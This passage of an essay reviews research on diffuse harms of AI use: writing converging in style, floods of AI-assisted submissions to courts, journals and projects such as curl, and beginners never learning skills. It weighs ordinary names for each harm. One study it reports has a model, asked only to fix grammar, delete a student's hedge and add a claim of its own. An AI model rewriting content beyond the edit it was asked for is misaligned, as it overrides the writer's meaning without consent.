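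A second test avoids that problem. The researchers took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three language models revise them using experts' comments. The students' own revisions had made small changes in many directions, but the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, whichever company had built them. They did this even when asked only to correct grammar. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model asked to fix the grammar deleted "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

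It is much harder to show that writing across the whole internet has converged. Researchers often turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate the average similarity between all pairs of texts:

$$H = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} x_i \cdot x_j$$

Here *n* is the number of texts and $x_i$ is the embedding of text *i*, scaled to length 1. Identical embeddings have a product of 1, so a higher *H* should mean more similar texts. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that with some software *H* mostly tracks text length. They cut the same Reddit comments to 10 words and to 150 words, and *H* was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones. An earlier study by Liu had reported that conservatives' comments became more alike after ChatGPT's release, based on a rise of 0.0081, about an eighth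 of that difference. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81% of the difference the earlier study had found between conservatives and liberals remained.

However, Liu and Shu treat Doshi and Hauser's result as genuine. So there is good evidence that AI help can make a group's writing more alike, but much weaker evidence that it has already done so across whole websites.

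Researchers usually call it "homogenization" when AI makes people's writing sound the same, although "outcome homogenization" already means something else in hiring. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses "linguistic monoculture" instead, and *Argument Collapse* (2026) uses "argument collapse". Experiments have repeatedly found this harm, but it doesn't need a long description, because "everyone's writing sounds the same now" is easy to understand. The effect is also not always harmful, since a job applicant writing in her second language may be glad to sound like everyone else.

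A name might help teachers and editors ask for software that gives different people different suggestions. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes an experiment that tests a related remedy by comparing writers with one general assistant to writers with two specialised ones.

### More submissions than people can read

The effort of writing a short story, a lawsuit or a software bug report used to limit how many arrived. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* that AI has removed this limit and that the people who receive them can't keep up. They list courts, journals, software projects and employers among those affected, but give no figures.

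Delays can grow much faster than the number of submissions. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a team can handle *μ* submissions a week, *λ* arrive at random times, and the average time from arrival to decision is

$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

If a team can handle ten items a week and eight arrive, it finishes an item half a week after it arrives, on average. If 9.5 arrive each week, the average rises to two weeks. If eleven arrive, the backlog grows by about one item a week until someone on the team stops reading them.

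The evidence from courts is extensive but disputed. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases. People without lawyers had long brought about 11% of these cases, but their share had risen to 16.8% by the 2025 financial year. By mid-2025, the number of motions, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of self-represented cases was 158% above its average before capable chatbots. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, the share containing AI-generated text rose from almost zero to 18% in early 2026. A second study, *The New Pro Se*, found a similar increase in self-representation.

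Shah and Levy do not claim to show that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings began to climb in 2021, as household debt was growing, and that the share of people without lawyers had also risen between 2008 and 2012. It objects to calling these people a "burden" when they now lose less often than before. A name for this harm could therefore hurt the litigants, some of whom presumably have good cases and no other help. 404 Media's headline, *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, already blames them.

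*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that editors of the journal *Organization Science* found a 42% rise in submissions. Heavily AI-generated papers accounted for nearly all of the increase, and the writing became harder to read. The editors reject almost all such papers, but somebody has to look at them first. They partly blame universities that reward academics for the number of papers they publish. In *Think differently*, Thiel (2026) replies that AI is not the root of the problem and could lower barriers for researchers.

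The recent history of curl suggests that "slop" does not cover all this. Volunteers and a few paid developers maintain curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In January 2026 they stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because fewer than 5% of the reports were correct. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, later wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the reports were better than ever and were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife was worried about his hours. The maintainers refused all security reports in July, and *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes their relief.

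Bug reports have improved at other projects besides curl. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects. AI was involved in 0.7% of the reports in 2024 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and maintainers confirmed a growing share of the AI-involved reports as valid. Maintainers still need time to check good reports and fix the bugs, so the overload can continue even after the slop has gone.

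*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes the name "AI-DDoS", after attacks that disable a website by flooding it with traffic. Across 294 projects, people submitted 6.8% more code changes in 2025 than the earlier trend predicted, or about 520 extra a week. That is fewer than two per project, and one-time contributors accounted for only about 25 of the 520. The acceptance rate for one-time contributors' changes was 18.18% lower than expected. The name misleadingly suggests a deliberate attack, and its definition is too narrow to describe curl's trouble in May because it covers only low-quality contributions.

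### Beginners without simple tasks

A junior lawyer who reads a few hundred routine contracts learns to recognize an odd clause. If her firm gives the routine contracts to an AI system, it saves money and can still hire experienced lawyers who learned elsewhere. If every firm does the same, there will eventually be few experienced lawyers to hire. The junior may not notice that she lacks the skill, because she never had it.

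"Deskilling" is the established word, but *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines it as the decay of a skill that someone already had. The paper calls deskilling the most visible failure of its kind because earlier assessments show what the person could once do. Beginners have no such record, and "never-skilling", a term from medical education, describes their situation better.

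The best-known field study concerns deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after experienced doctors began using AI during colonoscopies, they found growths called adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only nineteen doctors, that the patients differed between the two periods, and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. Even if the result is sound, it provides little evidence about people who are still learning.

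*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why evidence on beginners is scarce. Experiments repeatedly find that AI help can improve people's immediate work while their unaided ability stays the same or declines, but these studies are small. Companies have usage data on millions of people, but the data record tasks and not what anyone learned. The paper calls this blind spot the "stock–formation gap" and does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

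There are some early signs of this. Junior recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) feared they could not do parts of their job without AI. Many software projects set aside "good first issues", simple tasks for newcomers, and a mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues complained of contributors "monopolizing" the simplest ones. Mentors also reported they had stopped assigning tasks or blocked contributors. Projects that protect their maintainers this way may be turning away future maintainers.

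Beginners may instead be learning a different job. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that 35% of entry-level job advertisements now ask for AI skills, which suggests that employers are redefining these jobs around AI tools. But people who supervise an AI system have to recognise its mistakes, and it is unclear where beginners would learn to do that.

### The case for ordinary words

English already has words for harms that build up from many small acts, and people understand them without a philosopher's help.

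| Harm | Ordinary word | What the word leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts falling out of use | Assimilation | The people affected may not have joined, or even met, another community |
| Writing growing more alike | Conformity | Each writer may believe the idea was her own |
| Too many submissions | Congestion | A submission can cost far less to send than to read |
| Beginners losing simple tasks | Unemployment | A beginner can have a job and still not learn the trade |

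"Congestion" is the best name because it covers good submissions as well as bad ones and doesn't imply that anyone is at fault, since every driver in a traffic jam may have a good reason to be there. It also suggests a remedy, because cities charge drivers to enter crowded streets. A small fee might work for journals, but raising the $405 filing fee in federal courts would be a bad idea because it would keep out people who can't afford a lawyer. People can already debate such remedies using the word "congestion", so this harm has little need of a new name.

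"Conformity" is adequate for most purposes, and *The One-Word Census* (2026) already uses it for similar answers from 105 language models. "Assimilation" is a less complete name for the erasure of concepts, but it is too early to settle on a name for that harm before anyone has measured it.

"Unemployment" is the poorest fit of the four, and "deskilling" doesn't name this harm either. "Never-skilling" is ugly, but most people could guess what it means, and a trainee could ask about it before accepting a job. A hospital that took the term seriously could have its trainees do a set number of procedures without AI and record how well they did.
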